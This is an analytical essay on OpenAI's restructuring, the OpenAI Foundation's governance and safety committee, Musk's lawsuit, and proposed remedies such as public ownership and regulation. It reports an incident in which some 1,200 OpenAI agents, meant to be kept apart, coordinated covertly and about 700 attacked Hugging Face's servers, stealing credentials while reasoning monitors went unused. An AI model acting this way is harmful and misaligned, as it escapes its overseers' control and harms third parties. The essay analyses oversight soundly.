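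Common Dreams, a progressive news site, described the announcement as OpenAI "restructuring as a for-profit company" and paired Weissman's criticism with that of Steven Adler, a former safety leader at OpenAI. The description is misleading because OpenAI had run its business through a for-profit company since 2019 and the nonprofit still exists. Adler's complaint was different from Weissman's. He had written that day about OpenAI's neglect of known risks to users' mental health, which he traced to competition. OpenAI would face that competition even if a charity fully controlled it.

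Not for Private Gain's verdict was mixed. Its four authors were Whitmer and another lawyer from his group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology; Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode; and Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018. They called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but also "a substantial improvement" on the first plan. They described the nonprofit's loss of the right to govern AGI as "poignant", because the company had created its commercial arm only to pay for that goal.

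These two judgements are consistent because they compare the deal with different things. Compared with the 2019 structure, the public lost its claims on extraordinary profits and on AGI, and the mission lost its priority outside safety. The December 2024 plan, however, would have left the public with a much smaller stake and none of the legal rights the nonprofit still has over the company. Weissman compares the deal with a nonprofit that actually runs OpenAI. That may be what the law requires, but no such nonprofit had existed since at least November 2023.

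Lovely, writing for a socialist readership and a technical one, took a position between the two. In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, he judged the new safeguards weaker than the old control, under which profit was not supposed to influence decisions at all. He added that OpenAI had gone through a string of scandals while nominally under that control, which showed the limits of relying on corporate governance alone. He also questioned the requirement that most of the PBC's directors be independent, because the PBC's own board decides who counts as independent. His doubts about the new structure apply almost as much to the old one, which is a reason not to regret its loss too much.

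### The end of Musk's lawsuit

Musk's lawyers hoped a court would go further than the attorneys general. The day after the restructuring closed, Marc Toberoff, who led the case, said the officials could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Bonta's office had already refused Musk permission to sue in the state's name, so he had to rely on his position as an early donor who had given $38 million. He wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure and direct $150 billion to a charitable trust, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

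Musk lost on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that the jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed with it and said she had been ready to dismiss the claims "on the spot". Musk filed the case in August 2024, and Goldman reports a three-year limit, so the dispute was over what he knew or should have known by about August 2021, two years before the ouster and four before the restructuring. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that he promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

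*Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) argues that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. Musk was unusually rich and had his own reasons to hurt OpenAI, but the verdict still left the merits undecided. He owned a competitor, so his defeat shouldn't be counted as a win for capital over the public. But it does leave the two attorneys general with most of the responsibility for enforcing the mission.

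### Did the state beat the money?

OpenAI's executives announced that the nonprofit would lose control of the company, and public officials made them change their minds. This counts against the view that money always wins. Defenders of that view can reply that the officials won only what investors were willing to give up, because investors had never cared much about formal control. SoftBank's published condition and its reaction in May both support this reply.

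This reply is difficult to reconcile with how much investors cared about control after the ouster. They told Altman they never again wanted a nonprofit board to be able to put their money at risk. By that standard they failed, since the Foundation can still replace the PBC's entire board and block the release of its most valuable product. Perhaps they stopped worrying because the nonprofit board's members had changed. If so, they won in November 2023, when Altman and Microsoft discussed who would replace the old directors, and the restructuring only preserved that result.

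The investors' deadlines also worked partly against them. OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion if it did not finish restructuring by around the end of 2025, so anyone who could delay the deal had reason to expect concessions. The attorneys general could delay it by continuing their review or going to court. A private critic making the same arguments without that power would probably have got much less, as Whitmer's group more or less acknowledged when it thanked both offices.

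The attorneys general enforce a law, so their intervention does not by itself contradict step 6 of the left argument, that no voluntary structure can bind capital. It is an example of what Dunn recommended in 2023, when he wrote that only the state could control AI companies. It is also a modest counterexample to Pistor, who thought states had rarely been willing to try. But the attorneys general had this power only because OpenAI's founders voluntarily set up a charity in 2015. Musk's xAI had no charity above it, so no attorney general could have demanded the same terms from it. Step 6 therefore needs an exception for voluntary structures that put a company's assets under a public official's supervision.

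The exception covers less than the 2019 structure promised. Jennings and Bonta defended the nonprofit's power over safety but let OpenAI drop the profit caps and the nonprofit's exclusive claim to AGI. The caps were the part of OpenAI's structure that most directly limited investors, and SoftBank had made their removal a condition of its investment.

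## Has the nonprofit used its control since October 2025?

The OpenAI Foundation has used its control a little. It has appointed new directors to the company's board, and the chair of its safety committee testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. But nobody outside OpenAI can say what the committee did in the weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. The evidence from the first year is clear about the Foundation's formal control but much weaker about its effective control.

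### Control without ownership

The Foundation appoints the company's directors through its Class N shares, which are separate from the common stock that gives it a claim on the company's value. It could therefore sell all its common stock and still choose the board. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N shares or to create any other stock that carries a vote for directors.

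Selling shares would still weaken the Foundation's control, because its common stock helps to protect directors whom other shareholders want to remove. With its original 26 per cent stake, the Foundation could block a removal unless about 90 per cent of the remaining shares were voted in favour. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that a fundraising round in March 2026 may have diluted the stake to 22.3 per cent, which would lower that threshold to about 86 per cent. If the Foundation sold all its common stock, the threshold would fall to 67 per cent.

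In July 2026 the Class N shares became part of an argument about OpenAI's planned stock market listing. Catherine Bracy, who runs the advocacy group TechEquity, and Orson Aguilar explained in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) why their coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, had written to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales. They argued that many buyers would not realise that a charity controls the company and must put its mission above the share price. The charity also has authority over "safety and security decisions", a term the company's articles of incorporation do not define. They wanted the SEC to pause the sale or impose conditions until OpenAI fully disclosed these risks. The SEC had recently proposed requiring less disclosure from highly valued companies, and OpenAI might be worth $1 trillion.

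This warning and the coalition's complaint that the nonprofit has been too weak can both be true if the Foundation has strong rights that its present directors are unwilling to use. A later board might use those rights, or an attorney general might go to court to make this one use them, and anyone who buys OpenAI's shares at full price is betting that neither will happen.

### Whom the Foundation appointed

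The clearest use of the Class N shares so far came in July 2026, when David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs BNY, two banks that are OpenAI customers. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the nine people who then sat on both boards had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Altman is the only OpenAI employee among the nine, so the board has an independent majority if independence just means not working for the company.

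Some of these ties give directors a reason to be cautious, because a bank that relies on OpenAI's models would suffer if an unsafe release exposed its systems. But directors who do business with a company have more to lose from a quarrel with its chief executive than Toner and McCauley had in 2023.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website marking the restructuring's first anniversary in October 2026, mainly criticizes the overlap between the boards. EyesOnOpenAI appears to have produced it, since the site links to the online file store that holds the coalition's letters and refers to a letter its authors sent Bonta in May 2026. It assesses OpenAI on subjects taken from the law and from the company's agreement with Bonta. On nonprofit control and board governance, it concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements but not their intent, because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit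 on the company's board. On AI safety, it concludes that OpenAI removed safety from its mission and has since dismantled safety teams.

The coalition has an interest in the Foundation failing as an overseer, because success would make its earlier position look mistaken. In 2025 the coalition asked Bonta to stop the restructuring and give the nonprofit's assets to independent charities. Some of its members are charities of the kind that might have benefited from such a transfer. The authors also write that it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profits, so they expected failure from the start.

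The Report Card's count of directors is correct and easy to check. Its safety verdict is less reliable. The summary criticizes OpenAI for dissolving four safety groups since the restructuring, but two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, closed in 2024, so at most two closures fall in the year under review. One of those is the Preparedness team, which, according to the Report Card, OpenAI dissolved right before the Hugging Face breach.

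OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement at the time of the restructuring, as Fortune (2026) reported. Alnoor Ebrahim took this as a sign that profits now came ahead of safety. Not For Private Gain nevertheless judges that OpenAI has kept its promise not to change the mission, because OpenAI has announced no new wording since October 2025. Of the 20 commitments in the two states' agreements, the group rates five as kept and presumes that OpenAI is keeping another eight. It considers three potentially broken: the rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety matters, the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and the requirement for an independent majority on the board.

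### Paul Christiano joins

OpenAI had a year to find a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, it named Paul Christiano, who had led its alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on testing AI models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also joined the Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs, and can observe the company's board but not vote on it. He kept his government post but will take no part there in model evaluations or anything concerning OpenAI, so the government lost some of its expertise in testing these systems.

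The Report Card suggests the appointment was a public relations move, since OpenAI was being criticised over the Hugging Face breach. The timing is weak evidence of that, because OpenAI had to fill the seat by late October anyway. The choice of Christiano is some evidence that OpenAI did not want a quiet committee, since it could have found someone less worried about AI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He subjectively estimated the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years.

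Christiano said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, though he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members took the risks. He thought the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his appointment shows only a change in the committee's membership. His strongest leverage may be his ability to resign over safety rather than his role on the committee, because OpenAI would find it hard to explain to prospective shareholders why a director like him had left.

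### What the safety committee has delayed

Kolter testified at the Musk trial on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models." He said it had also asked for more information before its final review on many other occasions, which ended up delaying the model. He reported no pushback when the committee used its authority. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging but pointed out that outsiders do not know when or why the committee acted. The committee could already halt releases in 2024, so one or both formal requests may have come before the restructuring. The committee is not publicly known to have stopped a release permanently.

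OpenAI slowed down several times after the Hugging Face breach, but it presented each slowdown as the company's own decision. In August it wrote that it had paused for two weeks and was scaling up some of its most advanced training runs more slowly while it worked on safeguards. In late September it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns behind the delay. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

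The committee has final authority over releases, so it may have been involved in that decision. It had the same authority over the Astra model that OpenAI released at the start of September. The Ukrainian site InternetUA, relaying TechCrunch, reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents and that OpenAI had not answered a question about his view of its safety practices. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that a watchdog, the Midas Project, complained soon afterwards that OpenAI had released its Astra models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control. If that is right, the committee either allowed the releases without those documents or did not consider publishing them its responsibility.

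### The Hugging Face breach as a test of oversight

Not For Private Gain calls the breach the new arrangement's "most significant test yet". Its account, drawn largely from OpenAI's own disclosures, gives these dates for 2026:

- 12 May: AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart are already exchanging messages on an improvised internal board.
- 27 June: Staff trace suspicious activity to an evaluation, but advise that they do not need to stop it.
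- 4 July: The agents crash an internal server, and OpenAI patches it.
- 7 July: OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses that someone has attacked it.
- 21 July: OpenAI announces that its own models did it.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole its internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. OpenAI took a week to notice that its models were responsible. It had monitors for models' written reasoning but had not run them on these evaluations.

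On 27 June and again on 7 July, somebody at OpenAI had to choose between caution and continuing the tests. The company's certificate of incorporation requires directors to ignore shareholders' interests in such a choice, but that rule matters only if the choice reaches a director. Nobody outside the company knows whether it did, or whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes. If the committee had not heard, the Foundation was in much the same position as the old board, which learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. If the committee had heard and agreed to continue, it misjudged tests it had the power to stop. Either could have happened without an investor overruling anyone.

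Halting releases would also have come too late, since the models escaped during training and testing. The agreements with the two states give the committee oversight of "model development and deployment", so it could have looked at testing too. But that would mean following the daily work of thousands of employees, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that anyone on the Foundation's staff helps the committee's part-time members do that. As of September, the Foundation had no chief executive. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation of the breach.

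Bret Taylor's testimony suggests that the people in charge see the nonprofit mainly as a charity. Asked whether it had staff for AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This was partly a reasonable answer to a question about research, but it is a strange way for the nonprofit's chair to describe it when its committee can overrule the company on safety.

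OpenAI's written safety rules were also out of date. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it decides whether a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025 and does not mention the committee's power to stop a deployment. OpenAI had planned to add safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities before any model reached that level, but it gave Astra that rating for cybersecurity without having updated the document. In May 2026 it published a second, narrower framework to comply with Californian and European rules. California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million for each breach of this second framework. The stricter promises, such as halting development when a model reaches a critical level, appear only in the older document, so outsiders have less legal power to enforce them.

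### The largest charity in the United States

The Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing that The New York Times obtained. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's breakdown of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The nonprofit started that year with about $14 million. It now has more net assets than Harvard University or the Gates Foundation.

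The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. That is 0.025 per cent of its year-end holdings, although it received its new stake only two months before the end of the year. Its giving has since grown quickly. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor promised in March 2026 that it would invest at least $1 billion over the next year in disease research, the effects of AI on jobs, AI safety and community programmes. Some of this would count towards an earlier pledge of $25 billion. By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home, which also relayed the Times's reporting.

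Not For Private Gain considers this slow for an organisation whose company expects AGI soon. US law requires private foundations to spend about 5 per cent of their assets each year. That would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, but it is not legally a private foundation. The group also worries that the charity may pay for things the company would otherwise have bought. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic appeared to be contributing to it from their businesses. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026) reported in January that other nonprofits doubted the Foundation's independence.

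The size of the stake also affects oversight. The charity's wealth is almost entirely OpenAI stock, so a 1 per cent fall in the company's value would cost it about $1.4 billion, more than thirty times what it gave away in 2025. It cannot easily turn much of that stock into grants until the shares trade publicly. The charity is supposed to restrain investors, but it is now one of the company's two largest investors and has its own reasons to want a successful listing.

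### OpenAI's reply and the planned share sale

OpenAI answers its critics mostly by pointing to its structure. In its description of that structure, it says the nonprofit has "always" governed and controlled the for-profit business. That is true of the legal documents, but it leaves out how November 2023 ended. When the Foundation appointed Christiano, it said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and that the two attorneys general had helped improve the framework. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also urged California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits. These are substantial replies, but outsiders still cannot learn from them what the committee knew in June.

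OpenAI had filed its first paperwork for a listing by July 2026. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. Ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to look closely at Altman's personal investments in companies that deal with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's right to approve safety decisions will survive the listing. The committee's right rests on a contract OpenAI has not published. The company cannot reduce the Class N rights without the Foundation's consent, but nine of the 11 people who would decide on that consent also sit on the company's board.

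### What an unused veto can mean

The number of vetoes doesn't show whether the committee influences OpenAI's decisions. If it rarely blocks anything, executives may be ignoring it, proposing nothing it needs to block, or dropping risky plans because they expect it to object. Suppose OpenAI plans ten releases in a year and two are unsafe. If the committee is powerless, all ten go out. The two unsafe models are held back whether executives are careful on their own or fear a veto. The committee casts no veto in any of these three cases.

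Kolter testified that the committee asked for delays and met no resistance, so it is unlikely to be completely powerless. But executives who already agreed with him would have had no reason to resist. A much better test would be a model that executives wanted to sell but OpenAI held back, losing revenue, because the committee refused to approve it. The planned launch date, the committee's objection and the eventual launch date would be enough to show this. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to require written records of the committee's decisions as it made them. OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, which would be an obvious place to disclose these dates. It had published none by September 2026, when the first was nearly due.

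It is harder to tell whether executives are careful by nature or because they fear the committee. One way is to compare decisions the committee reviews with similar ones it doesn't, since naturally careful executives should treat both alike. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it might act without authorisation, but in July it had restarted its cybersecurity tests three days after agents crashed a server. This difference would make sense if the committee mainly watches releases and executives behave better where it is watching. But the breach happened between the two decisions and may have taught OpenAI to be more careful everywhere. Customers and regulators also see releases, so the company would have reason to take more care with them even without the committee. Emails in which staff changed a plan because they expected Kolter to object would be stronger evidence.

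The old board's right to dismiss Altman also looked effective before the directors used it. Halting one model is a much smaller step than removing a chief executive, and far fewer people would threaten to resign over it. The risk would be greatest if the committee blocked an important model shortly before the listing, when employees would again be waiting to sell their shares.

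## What remedies follow from each account?

The accounts of the crisis differ most over what should happen next. Left writers and safety insiders agree that nobody should rely on a company's own structure to keep AI safe. They disagree about whether outsiders should supervise the private owners or replace them, and the left is also divided on this.

### Public ownership

Roberts ended his November 2023 essay with the most ambitious remedy: taking AI away from entrepreneurs such as Altman and giants such as Microsoft, and setting up an "international, non-commercial research institute akin to Cern", the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments run jointly. He gave the idea two sentences and did not discuss who would pay. The proposal follows from the last step of the left argument, that if no company can put anything ahead of profit, something other than a company has to develop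 AI.

The Conversation proposed milder remedies after the same week. It called for regulation, "democratic ownership models", and state funding of work that companies neglect, such as safety and transparency. It did not say whether the existing companies should have new owners.

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for public ownership of stock in the largest American AI companies. His office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, describes a one-time 50 per cent tax on the companies' stock, which would go into a public fund. Seven commissioners would vote the shares to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion and said a 5 per cent annual dividend could pay every American more than $1,000.

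LPE Project, a site for left-leaning legal scholarship, defends a tax payable in shares by citing a 1929 Supreme Court ruling that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. Winning political support is harder. Fortune (2026) reported that the bill had no official cosponsors when the senator introduced it.

Half the votes would give the public less formal control than OpenAI's old board had, and that board lost because its staff could leave. The bill would partly address this weakness, since staff who moved to another large AI company would find the same public shareholder there.

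Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and the security expert Bruce Schneier raise a different problem. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they argue that a government with trillions of dollars in AI stock would want the stock to rise, and so would want weaker rules and less competition. They point to Norway, whose stakes in oil companies do not seem to have made those companies greener. On the senator's figures, a safety pause that cut AI valuations by 10 per cent would cost the fund $700 billion, or two years of dividends. The OpenAI Foundation already has a smaller version of this conflict. Sanders and Schneier would rather tax AI companies' energy use and build public models to compete with them. Their example is Switzerland's Apertus, which they concede does not seriously compete with the best commercial models on performance.

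People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank, replied that a state owner behaves as its officials want it to. Some state enterprises make large profits, and others lose money to provide a public service. The think tank added that an owner can step in without waiting years for a new law, citing Trump's use of the government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel to keep an Illinois plant open.

Quick action would have mattered in the weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but a public commissioner could have stopped OpenAI's tests only if somebody had reported the warning signs. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. A new owner would also depend on the company's leaders for information.

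Several socialists oppose the senator's plan because they do not think state ownership is the same as public control. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) argues that the people whose lives AI is reshaping should make the decisions, not just elected officials. It takes up Cecilia Rikap's point that ownership does not equal control. Rikap also thinks an American scheme would be unjust to the rest of the world, whose data helped train the models. WSWS (2026), a Trotskyist site, predicts that a state with half the shares would bail the companies out and tie them to the military. It wants workers to expropriate the companies and run them. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) goes further and calls AI a weapon for cheapening labour, whoever owns it.

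Altman was more receptive than some of these socialists. In *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report that he told the senator he too wanted the public to have equity in AI companies, but could not support 50 per cent. OpenAI had proposed its own "Public Wealth Fund" that April, and Fortune reported industry guesses of a stake between 1 and 5 per cent. A stake that small would provide a share of the profits but little power to block decisions. Tech Policy Press warned that such stakes might serve the companies as "political insurance".

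Other proposals would apply only if the companies fail. In Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Dustin Guastella argues that if taxpayers have to bail out the industry, they should own it. Schneier and Sanders made a similar proposal in August in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They would turn the two companies into national laboratories with pay in line with the civil service, and employees who found that too low "can go elsewhere".

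Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in November 2023. A public laboratory that paid civil service salaries could keep its researchers only if no private lab still offered much more, as Schneier and Sanders partly acknowledge. Investors had not rejected either company by early December 2026.

### Would a public laboratory escape the race?

One country's laboratory probably would not prevent the corner-cutting that Brundage blamed on mutual suspicion. Governments could also distrust each other, and they would have military reasons to hurry.

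An international institute might do better if the main rivals joined it. According to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, a network of European AI researchers attributes CERN's success to its treaty, which gives it legitimacy and steady funding, and to its freedom from direct control by industry or any single nation. But CERN could do its work whether or not anyone else built a particle accelerator. Unless the United States and China limited their own projects, an AI institute would just be another competitor in the race and couldn't end it.

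A publicly backed developer would also have little money compared with the private industry. CFG, a European think tank, estimated that a world-class public-private AI developer would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, or at most about €12 billion a year. Guastella cites a Bloomberg report that financiers planned to put some $700 billion into the AI industry in 2026. CFG's developer would have roughly 2 per cent of that a year, although the $700 billion covers many companies.

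Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also talked about a CERN for AI. New Savanna (2026), a blog, quotes him saying of an AI pause that "it's no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards, and that international cooperation is "a little bit tricky at the moment". Senator Sanders has tried to start such cooperation. According to Common Dreams, he brought American and Chinese AI experts together at the US Capitol in April 2026 and called for progress towards a treaty against uncontrollable superintelligence.

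A treaty that let governments inspect one another's work would also ease the race between private companies, achieving much of what Roberts expected from public ownership. He could answer that private owners will lobby against any treaty that costs them money, so governments may have to remove those owners first.

Brundage also has a vision of a "CERN for AI", so the idea is not exclusively socialist. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he cautions that such projects could turn out very differently depending on their design, and he doubts he will keep using the term. The open choices include whether the project would complement existing efforts and how to commercialise its results. Roberts had already ruled out commercialisation.

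### Can regulators resist the same money?

Reich turned to government regulation because he thought private enterprise could not police itself, though he was unsure that government could resist big money either.

Toner and McCauley reached a similar conclusion in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that they had joined OpenAI's board with cautious hopes for its experiment but now believed that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They wanted governments to start building effective rules at once. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two of the directors who replaced them, published a reply in which they rejected Toner and McCauley's account of events at OpenAI and pointed to the outside review they had commissioned.

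The article is closer to the left reading than Toner and McCauley's 2026 testimony, which was mostly about why they no longer trusted Altman. The two are consistent, since they dismissed him because they mistrusted him and thought a structure like OpenAI's could not be relied on because of profit incentives. They therefore accepted something close to step 6 of the left argument, that no voluntary structure can bind capital, but did not ask for an end to private ownership.

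In a TED talk that year, according to OODA Loop, Toner called for outside auditors, so that AI companies "aren't just grading their own homework", and for a system for reporting incidents. Both proposals address the old board's trouble finding out what the company was doing.

Money is as much a problem for these remedies as it was for the board. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*, write that AI companies and their boosters spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections. Members of the new Congress want strict rules anyway, according to Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute. But their bills would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

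Companies can also influence what kind of regulator they get. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July 2026 that the industry and the Trump administration might agree on a body like FINRA, which American brokerage firms fund and which regulates them under SEC supervision. That would be a partial return to the self-governance Toner and McCauley had given up on, though under a public agency.

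Anthropic has promoted a draft bill under which regulators could block a model that might kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) unfairly describes this as permission to kill up to 50 people; a threshold for blocking a model does not make smaller harms lawful. But a company's own draft is a poor starting point for rules that Toner and McCauley had urged policymakers to write independently of the leading companies.

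The attorneys general, who already had the legal power to hold up OpenAI's restructuring, won back some nonprofit control, which shows that officials can resist to some degree. Legislators who need a new law are in a weaker position, because companies can spend money on every election and vote before it passes. Corporate money is therefore likely to do more to prevent new powers than to defeat existing ones.

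### Two ways to rescue the nonprofit

In January 2024, Public Citizen began asking California's attorney general to investigate OpenAI. It argued in its letter that "for-profit interests defeated non-profit considerations" in the crisis (Insurance Journal, 2024). As a remedy, it eventually proposed dissolving the nonprofit and giving its assets to new charities with no ties to OpenAI.

Public Citizen's *OpenAI’s For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise* gives the fullest argument for an independent charity. Altman ran the company and sat on the nonprofit's board, so he would be on both sides of any negotiation over what the company owed the charity. The letter adds that hiring an outside adjudicator would not help, because the same conflicted people would pay for it. When OpenAI later proposed giving the nonprofit a $100 billion stake, Public Citizen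 added that if the attorneys general would not dissolve the nonprofit, they should at least send the payment to independent charities. Fred Blackwell of the San Francisco Foundation also wanted "an independent entity" to emerge, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*, though he did not oppose the conversion.

This remedy rests on step 3, that people with money at stake reversed the board's decision. The letter cites the board of November 2023 as the model of a true nonprofit board, but that board was already independent of investors and its decision was still reversed. A new charity could spend $130 billion well without being able to delay the release of a single model. Public Citizen's plan would therefore protect the charity's money more than it would protect the public from the company's products.

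Page Hedley and nine other former OpenAI employees joined the April 2025 letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. "Ultimately, I'm worried about who owns and controls this technology once it's created," Hedley said in the Associated Press article *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion*. A socialist could have said the same, but Hedley's group wanted the original nonprofit to keep control. Fortune reported their warning that without nonprofit control, the attorneys general would lose their power to protect the public.

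Two other signatories of that letter, the lawyers Dorff and Whitmer (2025), described in June how to make the control enforceable. In *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, they wanted OpenAI to write the mission's absolute priority into the PBC's charter and to define there what "safe" and "benefits all of humanity" mean. An independent enforcer with enough resources, such as the attorneys general or a commission of AI experts, would then hold the company to the charter. The final terms gave the mission priority only on safety and security.

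Even an enforceable right would not provide the nonprofit with staff or computing power. Without them, an independent board can probably keep its seats and legal rights, but cannot count on winning a serious dispute. Hiring staff would be fairly cheap. A tenth of 1 per cent of the Foundation's original $130 billion stake would be $130 million a year, enough for a large team of investigators, if the Foundation could turn that much stock into cash. With such a team, the directors of 2023 could have checked Sutskever's memo and presented evidence to the employees. Computing power is harder to secure, because the nonprofit would need a supplier that could not hire OpenAI's employees and carry on without the nonprofit. A contract could cancel the supplier's licence to the technology if it did this, but few investors would accept such a contract.

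IAI's *We need to democratize AI* questions whether a handful of appointed directors should have such power at all. It argues for corporate governance with a better claim to represent humanity's interests, and is skeptical of state regulation, which it calls sluggish. Deciding who votes is difficult. OpenAI's employees would have voted for Altman, and nobody has worked out how to hold a vote of all humanity.

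### Protection for people who speak out

The crisis is a good reason for the protections that signatories of the 2024 "right to warn" letter wanted, because McCauley learned of the breach in India only from an employee. The three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 made a related point in the title of their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Hundreds of their colleagues had signed the July 2026 letter on slowing AI development.

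But warnings help little if the people who receive them can't act on them. OpenAI's directors had many complaints about Altman in 2023 but could not make his dismissal last. Legal protection can also leave out people who need it. A law that covered reports to government agencies would not necessarily have helped Korbak, who said OpenAI fired him over his communications with METR, a private nonprofit.

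### Must private ownership end?

| Remedy | What in the crisis supports it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Public ownership or a CERN for AI | Profit overrode the mission | States race too, and public owners also want returns |
| Government regulation | A company could not restrain itself | The same money can buy political influence |
| New, independent charities | The company took over its nonprofit | They could not stop a release |
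| Enforceable nonprofit control | Legal rights failed under pressure | Staff and computing remain with the company |
| Outside audits and protected warnings | The directors could not learn what was happening | Somebody must have the power to act on them |

Verfassungsblog (2026), a site for constitutional lawyers, concluded from Musk's lawsuit that neither regulation nor private arrangements are enough to make AI serve the public. Most of the people in this dispute could agree with that. They would still disagree about who should own AI companies, and they do not divide neatly into the left and the insiders on that question. Reich and Public Citizen would leave the companies in private hands, while Brundage has considered an international project that might partly resemble what Roberts wants.

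Much of the disagreement over remedies comes from different explanations of the crisis. If the board lost because investors wanted profits, it might have won under different owners. If it lost because of ignorance and competition, a public laboratory would need auditors and protected whistleblowers as much as OpenAI does, because its directors could not vote against a danger nobody had reported. Inspection is useful under any owner and easier to win than a 50 per cent tax, which is a reason to start with it. A socialist would answer that delaying a change of ownership gives the present owners time to buy the influence to keep inspection weak.
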